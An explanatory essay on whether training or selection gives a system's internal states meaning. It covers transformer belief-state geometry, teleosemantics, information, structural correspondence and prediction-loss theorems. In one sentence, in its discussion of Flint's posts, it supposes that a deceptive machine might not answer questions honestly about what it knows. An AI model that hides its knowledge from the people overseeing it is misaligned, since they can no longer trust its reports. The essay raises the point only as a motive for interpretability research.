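# Does optimising a system to match the world give its internal states meaning?

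## What does it mean to ask whether an optimised map is about its territory?

Beliefs, perceptions and other mental states are about things. A belief that spring is coming is about spring, and is true or false depending on whether spring is coming. Theories of mental content are meant to explain how a physical thing, such as a pattern of firing in nerve cells, can be about anything at all. One family of theories appeals to the process that shaped the thing, whether natural selection, learning or, in recent debates, the training of artificial neural networks. Such processes can make a system's internal states closely match some part of the world. Philosophers disagree about whether the match, or the process that produced it, is enough to give those states meaning.

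### A network that predicts three letters

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network on a stream of the letters A, B and C. The stream came from a random process with three hidden states, one for each letter. At every step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two with probability 0.05 each. It then outputs the letter for the state it is now in with probability 0.85, or one of the other two letters with probability 0.075 each. The network received only the letters, and its only task was to assign probabilities to the next one.

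An observer who knew how the process worked would predict by keeping track of where it probably was. Before any letter arrives, each hidden state has probability 1/3. After an A, the probabilities become 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. A second A lifts the leading figure to about 0.97, whereas a B in its place gives roughly 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. The general rule is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the row of three probabilities before the new letter x, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each hidden state to each other one while printing x. **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator only makes the new probabilities add up to one. Each triple of probabilities is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state. The points the rule can reach form a fractal.

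Shai and colleagues then looked for this fractal inside the network. As the network reads each letter, it computes a list of 64 numbers, called its activation vector. They fitted one linear map from these vectors to the observer's probabilities, and the fractal appeared. It also appeared when they fitted the map on a fifth of the data and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled which vectors went with which probabilities, the fractal collapsed to a point in the middle of the triangle. The fractal had emerged gradually over training, although training did not include the hidden states.

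The experiment supports the claim that the vector varies in step with what an ideal observer would believe. We would also need a theory of what makes a state about something to conclude that the network takes the process to be in its A state when the vector lands near the A corner.

A trained network matches the most compact model of its data, which may or may not be the process that produced them. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden mechanisms could produce exactly the same stream, and they expect networks to settle on the smallest. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks on a sequence that no finite classical mechanism can generate, though a single quantum bit of memory can. The networks came to match beliefs about the quantum bit. But the probability of every such sequence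 can be calculated with ordinary linear algebra, so the data need not come from a quantum device.

### Content, vehicles and error

A state with representational content can be accurate or inaccurate. Its content is what it represents as being so, and its accuracy conditions are what would have to be true for it to be accurate. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content, such as a firing pattern in a brain or the 64 numbers in the network. One can measure a vehicle in full detail and still not know its content, much as one can measure the ink of a word in an unknown language without learning what the word means.

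A state misrepresents when its content does not fit how things are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. The target, the thing the state is aimed at on this occasion, is the paper, but the content is *cat*. Many philosophers treat the capacity for such mistakes as essential to representation, because a state that could not be wrong about cats would not be representing anything as a cat.

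Suppose the letter process is in its B state but misprints twice in a row, producing two As. The network's vector moves close to the A corner. If the vector is about the hidden state, it is wrong, even if it is reasonable given the evidence. If it is only about the letters so far and how strongly they favour A, there is no error. If it has no content, it can't be right or wrong. All three descriptions fit every number in the experiment.

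Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "represent". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use it. In the most permissive usage, common in machine learning, a state represents whatever it carries information about. A stricter usage requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use, and a still stricter one requires that the system actually use it. On the permissive usage, the network represents the hidden process, since its activations carry information about that process. But a theory of content has to supply a principle for identifying misrepresentation and a definite answer to what a given state is about, and Baker and colleagues note that the permissive usage supplies neither.

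### Maps, optimisation and training

Writers on this question often borrow the image of a map and its territory from Alfred Korzybski, a Polish-American engineer who founded a school of thought about language called general semantics. The essay *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity* traces the image to a lecture Korzybski gave to the American Mathematical Society in December 1931. In the lecture's example, if a correct map puts Dresden between Paris and Warsaw, then Dresden lies between them on the ground. The lecture also contained the line people still repeat, that a map is not the territory. Korzybski used it again in the 1933 book *Science and Sanity*, adding in the same sentence that a correct map is useful because its structure is similar to the territory's.

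In this debate, the map is a system's internal states, the territory is the part of the world they fit, and map-territory correspondence is the match between them. The image can blur the difference between being about a territory and matching it. To use Korzybski's cities, a map that puts Warsaw between Paris and Dresden is wrong about Europe, but it can only be wrong about Europe if it is about Europe. Similar structure explains why the correct map is correct, but it does not obviously explain why the incorrect one is a map of those cities.

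Optimisation, as the word is used here, covers any process that changes a system so that it scores better by some standard. Natural selection does this to lineages of organisms, and learning does it to individual animals. In machine learning the standard is explicit. The training objective is a quantity that the training procedure drives up or down, and for the letter network it was the prediction error

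L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is the average, over N letters, of how surprising the network's own probabilities made the letter that actually came next. After each batch of sequences the procedure nudged the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that fix how it computes, in the direction that lowered L. The formula contains letters and probabilities of letters. It has no term for the hidden states.

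Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are first trained in the same way on a far larger scale. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes this first stage, pretraining, and a second, post-training. In pretraining, a network reads a corpus that often runs to trillions of words, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and learns to assign a probability to each possible next token. After every prediction, the procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual token more probable in that context. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it further on selected examples of requests and good replies, and then on replies that people have ranked, so that it favours answers people judge helpful, honest and harmless. The standard for improvement therefore changes from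 matching text to satisfying human judges. Millière and Buckner also warn against concluding that a model does nothing but predict tokens just because its pretraining rewarded only prediction. The objective determines which outputs are rewarded, and how the model produces them internally is a separate empirical question.

### Demski's formula and three ways to read it

In the short post *Teleosemantics!* (2023), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski proposed that the meaning of a symbolic construct is "what the symbolic construct has been optimized to accurately reflect." Apart from the objections to bare correspondence, Demski had come to think that the map-and-territory image leaves out whoever makes and reads the map. Demski wanted something more like a map that draws itself. On this proposal, the map is about the territory, and not the reverse, because optimisation selected the map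 to fit the territory.

Demski presents this as a conversion to an existing theory, teleosemantics, and credits the philosopher Steve Petersen with the introduction. Teleosemantics is a family of views that hold that a state's content depends at least partly on the function of that state or of the systems that produce and use it. Its defenders usually take a thing's function to be what it was selected for, as the heart was selected for pumping blood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the view through 1980s work by Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Fred Dretske, who allowed that functions could come from learning as well as natural selection. Demski also sees the view as closely related to Brian Cantwell Smith's book *On the Origin of Objects*. The formula is narrower than the tradition in one respect, since it covers only optimisation for accuracy, whereas a traditional function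 can be any effect that selection favoured.

The claim that training optimised the letter network to match its source, and thereby gave the network's states content, can be read in at least three ways. It could mean that optimisation tends to cause correspondence, that optimisation is how systems usually come to have content, or that having content consists in having a history of optimisation.

The claim that optimisation tends to cause correspondence is empirical, and the letter network supports it. So does the work of Riechers and colleagues, who found that networks with random, untrained weights fit the predicted patterns badly. But in easy cases, some of the match can come from the input and the network's wiring. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small networks on sequences from a process with four hidden states and tried to recover, from the activations alone,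 how the process moves between them. When the printed symbols revealed the hidden state fairly clearly, the recovered law had an error of 0.114 on a standard scale where zero is perfect, and an untrained network of the same design did almost as well, at 0.120. Training made a clear difference only when the symbols were less revealing (0.221 against 0.271), and when they revealed very little, the method recovered nothing from either network. A network's design can also favour some kinds of match over others. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained networks on five hidden processes merged into a single stream, with no labels to separate them, and the networks came to track each process separately. They did so early in training even when added noise made separate tracking worse for prediction.

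A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the states have content. A locksmith who files a key until it turns has optimised its shape, and the finished key corresponds closely to the pins of the lock. Nobody thinks the key is true of the lock, or that a badly cut key is false of it. The sceptic can take the same view of the 64 numbers, which training adjusted until the predictions came out right. The linear map that turns these numbers into probabilities came from the researchers, who fitted it using the correct answers.

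The claim that optimisation is how systems usually come to have content goes further, because it grants that the states have content, but it leaves open what content is. Suppose a state has content when it matches something in the world and the system relies on the match to do its job. Reading probabilities off a vector cannot establish this reliance, but intervening on the system can give evidence of it. X replaced a network's activation at one point in a sequence with an activation taken from another sequence. When the symbols were fairly revealing, the network's predictions changed much more if the replacement came from a different recovered state than if it came from the same one. If content requires only a match that the system relies on, then training is the normal way to get content but not part of what content is.

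On that view a network could have content without any training. Shai and colleagues mention a network whose weights a person chose by hand and which solves another of their prediction tasks perfectly, though its activations do not show the expected pattern under a linear map. But choosing weights so that the predictions come out right is itself a kind of optimisation. An imaginary case avoids this problem. If the random numbers that initialise a network happened to equal the weights of the trained letter network, the two networks would compute the same vectors and make the same predictions for every input. Both would have content about the hidden process if content consists in a match that the system uses, but only the trained one would if content consists in a history of optimisation.

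That verdict strikes many people as odd, and in 2025 Demski discussed the choice between an optimising history and a structure that only looks optimised. But an account that ties meaning to history can leave room for error, which an account that ties it to present fit struggles to do. Early in training, the letter network's vectors do not yet match the hidden process well. If their content came from the match, they would have little or none. If it comes from what training is selecting them to reflect, they can already have content that is wrong, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood.

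Demski's formula belongs with the historical claim, since it identifies meaning with what optimisation was for. Experiments on trained networks bear on it only indirectly. They can show that a match exists, that training produced it and that the network uses it, but someone who thinks content consists in something else can accept all of these results. The formula is also hard to apply to the opening case. Training selected the network's states for helping to predict letters, and in doing so made them fit the hidden process. The word "optimised" leaves open whether this counts as optimising the states to reflect the process or only the letters.

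### Content without understanding

Saying that a state has content in this sense is a much weaker claim than saying that the system understands anything. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière defend content in language models but set aside whether these models understand language, perform linguistic acts or have mental properties. They do not claim that a model knows what it means or has any conception of truth. Their thesis concerns what they call referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing in the world it represents. The published version (2026) gives two conditions for it: a state must stand in a suitable causal and informational relation to the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Neither condition mentions experience or comprehension.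 In a later post about the paper, they add that having states with content does not entail having a mind or being conscious.

The restriction applies beyond machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that teleological theories usually try to explain something more basic than how we grasp meanings or are conscious of them, something that grasping a meaning would presuppose. A state in a frog's visual system might be about flies, and might misrepresent a drifting pellet as a fly, even if the frog understands nothing about flies.

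*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what successful grounding gets us if it is not evidence that a model understands language. Part of the answer is that content helps explain a system's behaviour whether or not the system understands anything. If the letter network's vector is about the hidden process, then some of the network's bad predictions are mistakes about that process, and correcting the vector should correct the prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that grounded states may be a crucial step towards understanding, though unlikely to be sufficient for it. A commenter on their post objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. Coelho Mollo and Millière could agree and keep their thesis, because they need to show only that a state can be right or wrong about the temperature, not that anything understands it.

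## Why is a good fit between map and territory not enough?

A thermometer's reading correlates with temperature, and that correlation might be all that makes the reading about temperature. On this view, a state is about whatever it fits. Whether that is plausible depends on what "fit" means, and there are two exact senses. The first, from information theory, is how far the state of one thing narrows down the state of another. The second is how closely the pattern of relations among a map's parts matches the pattern among its territory's parts.

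### Information

Suppose a dial on a wall can point to "rain" or "dry". It rains on half of all days, the dial points to each word on half of all days, and dial and weather agree on 80% of days. Mutual information measures how much each tells an observer about the other:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

For each pair of states, the formula compares how often the pair occurs with how often it would occur if the dial and the weather were unrelated, which is 25% of days for each of the four pairs. The two matching pairs each occur on 40% of days, and the two mismatched pairs each occur on 10%. The sum is therefore 0.8 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.4, or about 0.28 bits. A perfect dial would carry one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question.

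Swapping x and y leaves the formula unchanged, so the weather also carries 0.28 bits about the dial. Yet nobody thinks the weather is about the dial. Baker and colleagues point out that if representing something is just carrying information about it, then causes and effects represent each other.

Mutual information doesn't measure error either. A second dial that disagrees with the weather on 80% of days carries the same 0.28 bits, because an observer who knows this can read it backwards. Nor do the separate terms of the sum identify errors. A negative term marks a pairing that is rarer than it would be by chance, such as a clear day with the first dial at "rain", which contributes log₂ 0.4. For the second dial, the negative terms belong to the days when it is right. Baker and colleagues make the same point about people wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image. At first the wearers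 reach to the wrong side of things, and we naturally say that their visual systems misrepresent where things are, but their visual states carry as much information about location as anyone else's.

Demski objects on different grounds in *Teleosemantics!*, arguing that information depends on probabilities and probabilities need a viewpoint. This seems only partly right, because the 80% in the example is a frequency, and frequencies do not depend on what anyone believes. However, someone does have to choose which days to count. In a desert town where it never rains, a dial carries zero bits about the local weather, because there are no rainy days to distinguish from dry ones. The same make of dial might carry a good deal of information if days from across the whole country were counted.

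The most sustained attempt to get something like meaning out of information is "The accumulation of knowledge", a series of posts by Alex Flint on the forum LessWrong. The opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), describes a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside. Someone points to one region and claims that knowledge is building up there. Flint wanted a definition that would settle the claim from the physical facts, without assuming that anything in the container is an agent or a computer. If a robot vacuum cleaner had learned a lot about human psychology, Flint wanted to be able to find out by looking inside it, since a deceptive machine might not answer questions honestly.

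Flint tried four definitions and rejected them all. The first was resemblance, which fails because a map in computer memory looks nothing like the ground. The second was growing mutual information between a region and its surroundings. This fails because light bouncing off the Earth leaves subatomic traces on a rock in orbit, so the rock gains enormous information about human affairs. The third counted only the information in digital states, such as the bits in a memory chip. That excludes the rock, but it ranks a computer that only records everything above a person who forgets the observations but builds usable models from them.

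The third definition fails for a general reason. Baker and colleagues note that processing a signal can at best preserve the information in it, and usually destroys some. So turning a year of video into a model of how people behave cannot add information about those people, even though the model is far more useful to anyone who has to deal with them. One commenter on Flint's post accepted that the rock has knowledge, while another asked how knowledge could then ever be absent. Flint's own answer was that information becomes knowledge only when something can act on it, which the fourth definition tried to capture.

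### Structure

Perhaps the dial is too simple to be a fair test. A street map has many parts, and the relations among them mirror relations among streets. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defines this kind of match precisely. Let v₁, v₂ and so on be vehicles, with a relation V among them, and let H be a relation among things in the world. There is a structural correspondence if some function f assigns each vehicle to a thing so that, for every pair,

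V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

The definition requires that two vehicles stand in relation V exactly when the things they map to stand in relation H. An accurate map with a scale of one centimetre to the kilometre satisfies it if V is being less than five centimetres apart on the page and H is being less than five kilometres apart on the ground.

A good fit between map and territory is not enough, because nearly everything else fits the territory too. Shea illustrates this with a group of macaques ranked by dominance. Four macaques can be paired with any four objects, such as cups on a shelf, in 24 ways. If one cup "outranks" another whenever its macaque dominates the other's macaque, any of these pairings preserves the dominance hierarchy perfectly. Although we read the relation among the cups off the macaques, a relation in the thin sense that logicians use is just a set of ordered pairs,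 and that set of pairs of cups existed before anyone thought of macaques.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) traces this worry back at least to the mathematician Max Newman. Bertrand Russell had argued that perception tells us about the structure of the external world and little else. Newman replied in 1928 that any large enough collection of things can be related in some way that gives it whatever structure you like. Saying only that the world has a certain structure therefore tells us almost nothing beyond how many things it contains.

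The same argument works against the theory that a mental state is about whatever it structurally resembles. Williams concludes that this theory would make every structure a representation and leave it very unclear what each one represents. This is awkward because structural correspondence was supposed to be the stricter requirement. As Artiga (2026) describes the debate, critics object that theories of representation count far too many things as representations, and defenders cite structural representations to show that at least some representations escape this objection.

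One could count only natural relations, such as distance or weight, and exclude gerrymandered ones. Shea thinks this would exclude too much and would still need a principled reason for favouring some relations over others. Demski's related doubt is that matching pieces of a map to pieces of reality requires some way of dividing both into pieces, and that any such division is part of somebody's perspective.

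### The best fit

A defender of correspondence can admit that there are countless matches but say that only the best one counts. Demski imagines sliding and rotating a semi-transparent map over the territory until it fits as well as possible. The false beliefs are the features that still don't line up. On this theory, falsehood is possible as long as most of the map is right.

Choosing the interpretation that fits best tends to explain mistakes away. Suppose a map wrongly puts Warsaw between Paris and Dresden. If we may choose which dot stands for which city, the best fit has the dot labelled "Warsaw" stand for Dresden and the dot labelled "Dresden" stand for Warsaw. The map then contains no error. To find the error, we need something other than fit to determine what each label refers to. A defender of the theory might say that other beliefs do this, such as the belief that Warsaw is the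 capital of Poland. That works if those other beliefs are mostly right, but it makes the meaning of one dot depend on everything else the person believes. Demski objects to this dependence, although some philosophers of language accept it.

Demski's main counterexample is a blindfolded person in Paris who believes they are in London. They might have a detailed picture of the streets around them that is wrong in every part. If the picture is about whatever it fits best, it is about London, and the person's beliefs about the street they are standing in count as true beliefs about another city. The best-fit theorist can reply that years of accurate beliefs about wherever the person was tie the picture to their present surroundings. Demski doubts that this past accuracy must outweigh the picture's fit with London. This seems right, because we can say that someone is wrong about where they are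 without adding up their past successes.

In another of Demski's cases, someone short of paper writes a love letter on a map. The letter doesn't match the terrain, but it isn't a mistake in the map. A best-fit theorist could exclude the letter because including it makes the fit worse, but the same rule would allow us to exclude every mistake the mapmaker made. We want to say that the mapmaker drew one set of marks to match the terrain and the lover wrote the other set for a different purpose. That distinction depends on how the marks were made, which we can't determine by comparing the finished map with the terrain.

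Accidental matches cause the same problem. A map fits countless things in the world well, some of them only by chance, and it may fit those better than the place the mapmaker surveyed.

### What optimisation adds

Demski's remedy is to ask which side changed to suit the other. The instrument maker adjusted the dial to match the weather, which gives the relation a direction that mutual information lacks. A thermostat's setting also carries a lot of information about the temperature of the room, but the heating changes the room to suit the setting, so we would call the setting an instruction rather than a report.

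The optimisation account also allows for error, as with the letter network early in training. If the maker's first attempt at a dial agreed with the weather on only 55% of days, it would carry less than 0.01 bits of information about the weather, but it would still be a weather dial, just a bad one. The account is also more local than the best-fit theory, because each symbol gets its meaning from what that symbol was optimised to reflect, so the letter on the map is not a problem for it.

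Demski uses "fit" to mean high mutual information that one can decode through "some specific intended correspondence". The correspondence has to be intended because a process that rewarded mutual information alone would favour the backwards dial as much as the ordinary one. But this account does not explain what makes pointing to "rain" correct on wet days. If the answer is the maker's intention, we have explained the dial's meaning by appeal to a mind whose states already mean something. Flint raised this objection in a comment on Demski's post, asking whether it starts a regress of minds behind minds. Some optimisers, such as natural selection, have no mind, but they have no intended decoding either, so something else would have to distinguish the two dials.

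Use could determine what a dial's positions mean, without anyone having to intend a code. Suppose the people in the house take an umbrella whenever the dial points to "rain", and throw out dials that leave them wet. Their behaviour distinguishes the ordinary dial from the backwards one, which points to "rain" when it is dry.

### Correspondence that a system exploits

Many philosophers think that a correspondence gives a state content only if the system exploits it, meaning that the system uses the correspondence and that the correspondence explains its success at some task. They think such use may be enough without Demski's optimisation for accuracy. Williams quotes a summary of this consensus by the philosophers Lee and Calder, in which a system undertakes a task, the outcome depends on a component that structurally resembles things relevant to the task, and success depends on how close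 the resemblance is.

The standard example is the rat hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. It contains place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular spot, such as the top right corner of a square arena. Shea stresses that this alone does not amount to a map. Each cell correlates with a place, but the cells are not arranged in the brain in the order of the places. They are map-like because of a relation among them: cells for nearby places tend to activate one another. When the rat is resting or about to set off, the cells fire in sequences that trace routes through the arena, often ending where the rat has found food. Evidence suggests that rats use these sequences to plan. In Shea's simplified version, the rat runs through several sequences that lead to the food and follows the one that finishes soonest. (The real search probably runs in parallel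 across many cells.) The shortest sequence picks out a short route only because co-activation among the cells matches closeness among the places.

Shea counts a correspondence as exploitable only if the system's processing is sensitive to the relation among the vehicles and the relation in the world matters to the system. Each requirement rules out a different kind of spurious match. Williams borrows Shea's example of neurons that differ slightly in colour. Their hues will correspond to something, but nothing in the brain responds to hue. Williams also imagines a frog whose neural activity happens to mirror the distances among asteroids in a distant galaxy. The frog's brain may well be sensitive to that pattern of activity, but the asteroids don't affect whether the frog eats.

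Shea's discussion of vervet monkeys shows how fine the distinction can be between having a structure that matches the world and using it. The monkeys have one alarm call for eagles, one for leopards and one for snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so we can define a relation among the calls that mirrors height. But the monkeys respond to each call separately. They use the correlation between each call and its predator, without using the relation among the calls.

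Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, describe how an experimenter could test whether the similarity between map and territory explains a system's success. They treat the degree of similarity and the degree of success as variables. Similarity causes success if changing the similarity, and nothing else that affects success, would change how well the system does. For example, worsening the match between co-activation and layout should make the rat worse at finding food in a maze without landmarks. One could worsen the match by interfering with the brain or by moving the walls. Moving the walls leaves the brain alone, which suggests that the match matters and not just the state of the cells. They expect greater similarity to improve success only up to a point, because a map with too much detail is too demanding to use, and one that follows past observations too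 closely predicts badly.

The cups fail these tests, and so does Flint's rock, because nothing uses the traces on its surface. A match can also pass the causal test only because it accompanies another match that actually has the causal effect. Williams considers this a real possibility for the structural matches researchers have found in language models.

Exploitation explains the case of the blindfolded person in Paris better than best fit does. Their picture represents London because they used it to get around London. Their belief that they are in London now is false because they are using it to guide their steps in Paris, where it will lead them the wrong way.

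### The map nobody used

Flint's fourth definition, in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), is close to the exploitation view, and Flint gave it up too. It uses a test that Flint calls kidnapping. A computer-driven go-kart senses a right-hand bend as it approaches, and at the last moment we replace it with a left-hand bend. The kart takes the new bend worse than if it had been approaching a left-hand bend all along, which shows how far its behaviour had become tied to one version of the track. A cruder kart that drives straight until it hits a wall does no worse after the swap, even if it has a hard drive full of sensor recordings. The test therefore excludes systems that only record, which were the counterexample to the third definition.

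Flint then considers a ship whose crew is charting a coastline. The chart is accurate, but the ship sinks before anyone steers by it. Swapping the coastline would not have changed anything the crew did, so by the kidnapping test no knowledge was building up on board. Flint finds this hard to accept, and the chart surely had content as well as accuracy, since it was right about the coast.

An exploitation theorist could respond by relaxing the demand for use. Baker and colleagues allow that a state held in working memory might count as used even if it never affects behaviour, and the theorist could go further and require only that the system could have used the map. The chart meets this condition, but the condition is so loose that the rock might meet it too, given a clever enough reader. A commenter on Flint's post suggested that we credit the ship with knowledge because we expect charts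 to be readable by agents in their surroundings. The theorist could also appeal to the history of charts in general. Sailors went on making charts because earlier ones had kept ships from running aground, and this chart gets its function from those earlier ones. I find this the most convincing reply, but it reintroduces a history of selection.

### Where the standard of success comes from

Exploitation explains why a rat's place cells represent the arena and not the other way round, since only the rat uses the match between them, to get around. This explanation doesn't appeal to optimisation, but it does rely on the idea of success, so it needs a way to tell successes from things that merely happen.

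The theory has to explain how a rat's map can be wrong. If the map had content only when the rat was exploiting a correspondence at that moment, a rat whose map is wrong today would have no correspondence to exploit, so its map would have no content and could not be wrong. The theory therefore has to take into account what the map does on other occasions, when things go well.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski define a component's function by how the mechanism is organised now, as whatever the component contributes to a capacity of the larger mechanism. The heart's function is to pump because that is what it contributes to circulation, and the hippocampal map contributes to navigation in the same way. Function on their account doesn't depend on the past, so an untrained duplicate of the letter network could have the same content as the trained one.

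The difficulty is in choosing which capacity counts. A good map makes a rat take short, regular routes, which might also make the rat easier for a snake to ambush. The similarity between map and maze would then be causally relevant to the rat being eaten, so by the intervention test alone the map would be "succeeding" at that too. A defender can sensibly reply that navigating helps keep the rat alive and being ambushed does not, but this reply adds a standard, the rat's survival, that is not part of the intervention test.

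Shea's account includes the standard. An outcome counts as one of the rat's tasks if the rat produces it robustly, from many starting points and by many routes, and if some process has stabilised the behaviour that produces it. That process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the behaviour's contribution to keeping the animal alive. The first two are plainly forms of optimisation, but the third hardly is. Getting to the food counts as a task because past rewards are why the rat keeps doing it, whereas being ambushed doesn't count because it gives the rat no reason to repeat the behaviour that led to it.

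Shea's theory therefore also uses optimisation, but differently from Demski's account. The rat learned through rewards for reaching food, not for having an accurate map. The map is about the arena because its accuracy helps to explain how the rat kept getting fed.

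## What must a system keep track of in order to predict well?

The rat's map became accurate without any reward for accuracy. How far this generalises is partly a mathematical question. If training rewards a system only for predicting well, or only for reaching its goals, which differences in the world must it keep track of to do as well as possible?

### The price of a coarse code

Suppose each day on an island is equally likely to be sunny, cloudy or stormy. The morning ferry sails with probability 0.9 on sunny or cloudy days and 0.1 on stormy days. The harbour master writes "Morning ferry:" in a log, followed by 1 if it sailed and 0 if it did not. A system has to predict the digit given only a code for the day's weather, and different kinds of day may share the same code.

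Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proved an exact formula for the lowest average prediction error that a given code allows:

L* = H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X)

W is the state of the world, here the day's weather. C is the context, the text so far. Y is the next token, here the digit. X is the system's code for W. L* is the error, measured here in bits, and is the same kind of quantity that training lowered in the letter network.

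The term H(Y | C, W) is the uncertainty about the next token that remains for someone who knows both the context and the exact state of the world. In the example it is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits, whatever the weather. No code can bring the error below this, because the ferry is slightly unpredictable even to someone who has looked out of the window. The term I(Y; W | C, X) is the error added by what the code leaves out about the world. It is the mutual information between the next token and the world given the context and the code, so it measures how much looking out of the window would still help someone who has both.

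| How the code groups the days | Lowest error (bits) | Price of the code (bits) | Size of the code (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny, cloudy and stormy all separate | 0.47 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Sunny with cloudy, stormy separate | 0.47 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Sunny with stormy, cloudy separate | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| All three together | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0 |

A system that groups sunny days with cloudy ones predicts just as well as before, because the ferry is equally likely to sail on either. If it groups sunny days with stormy ones, it has to make the same prediction for both, and the best one is a 0.5 chance of sailing. This raises its uncertainty on those days from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. Since they make up two-thirds of all days, its average uncertainty rises by 0.35 bits.

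Two states of the world are training-equivalent if they lead to the same next-token probabilities in every training context. Dalla Riva proves that a code adds no prediction loss exactly when it groups together only training-equivalent states.

The proof starts from the fact that, in a given context, the system must make the same prediction for all states that share a code. If the true distribution for a state is P and the system predicts Q, its expected error is H(P) + KL(P‖Q), where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q) measures how far Q is from P and is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The prediction that minimises the total error for states sharing a code is the average of their distributions, weighted by how common each state is. With that prediction, the error becomes H(Y | C, X), the uncertainty about the next token given the context and the code.

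A standard identity, the chain rule, splits this into H(Y | C, X, W) + I(Y; W | C, X). Anyone who knows the state can work out its code, so the X in the first of these terms adds nothing and the term is just H(Y | C, W). That gives the formula. The price of the code is then an average of the divergences between each state's distribution and its group's average. Since no divergence is negative, the price is zero only if every one of them is zero, and that happens only if the members of each group have the same distribution. (Strictly, they may differ in contexts that have probability zero in training.)

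The theorem assumes a finite number of world states and a code that stays fixed across contexts. It also assumes that the context is drawn independently of the state, so the system learns about the weather only through its code, not from the log. The theorem describes the best possible predictor but doesn't show that any training procedure finds it. Dalla Riva does prove that a model which scores well enough on enough data must have a code that loses no predictive accuracy. However, the amount of data needed depends on the number of possible codes, and there are about 52 trillion ways to group twenty states.

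To apply the theorem to a language model, Dalla Riva treats two states as having the same code if the model makes the same predictions after reading evidence for either. The code is therefore a fact about the model's behaviour, and the model's activations are only evidence of it. This makes the qualitative result less surprising than it first appears, because a model that predicts the same thing in two situations can't be giving the best prediction in both if the best predictions differ. The theorem's main contribution is an exact measure of how much worse the predictions are as a result.

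### What a good predictor can lose

A system trained on the ferry log doesn't need to distinguish sunny days from cloudy ones, but the theorem doesn't imply that it will merge them, since a code that keeps all three kinds of day apart also loses no predictive accuracy. Dalla Riva shows that the smallest code that loses no accuracy groups all training-equivalent states together and keeps everything else apart. In the example this is the 0.92-bit code, and a system that used it would keep no record of whether the sun was out. It is an open question whether real training procedures favour small codes strongly enough to produce this result.

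Adding more kinds of text can require a system to separate states it could previously treat alike, but never forces it to merge states it previously had to separate. If two states of the world lead to the same probabilities for every possible text, however, separating them cannot improve text prediction, even if an animal could tell them apart by smell.

A system under pressure to be simple may also lose distinctions that do help it predict. Dalla Riva models this pressure by adding a penalty to the error:

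J = L* + βH(X)

H(X) is the size of the code, and β sets how heavily size counts. Splitting a group in two lowers J when the improvement in prediction is greater than β times the increase in size. Starting from the code that lumps all days together, separating the storms reduces error by 0.48 bits and adds 0.92 bits to the code, so it lowers J if β is below about 0.52. If the ferry sailed on 80% of stormy days instead of 10%, the same split would reduce error by only 0.013 bits, and it would lower J only if β were below about 0.014. The formula includes a storm's effect on the log but not how much the storm matters to the passengers. Dalla Riva offers J as an explicit model of simplicity pressure and does not claim that ordinary training minimises it.

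A system that has lost a distinction predicts worse when a new context depends on it. Suppose the harbour master starts a new column, "Solar battery:", and enters a 1 if the battery was full by evening, which happens on 90% of sunny days and 10% of cloudy ones. A system whose code groups sunny and cloudy days together predicted the ferry perfectly, but it loses at least 0.35 bits per entry in the new column. Its earlier training also doesn't determine what it will predict there, since two systems with the same code and the same perfect score on the ferry can make opposite predictions about the battery. If a model with fixed weights makes the same predictions for two states in every context, no prompt will make it distinguish them.

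Dalla Riva looked for this kind of failure in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Networks trained on English, French and German predicted Italian and Finnish worse, and did worse still on the Voynich manuscript, which nobody has deciphered. Their predictions also differed more from one another as the text became less familiar. These results fit the theory, but almost any account of learning would have predicted them.

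Another experiment, by Dalla Riva, is more informative because it varied only how much of the training code kept its brackets. The networks were trained on Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets, and scored on how much better they predicted real code than the same code with its brackets shuffled. Networks trained without any brackets predicted both about equally well (a score of −0.002). The score rose to 0.46 when a tenth of the code had brackets, and to 0.78 when all of it did. The training data had no labels showing which code had balanced brackets. The networks became sensitive to the difference because it helped them predict the text.

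### Does selection favour seeing the world as it is?

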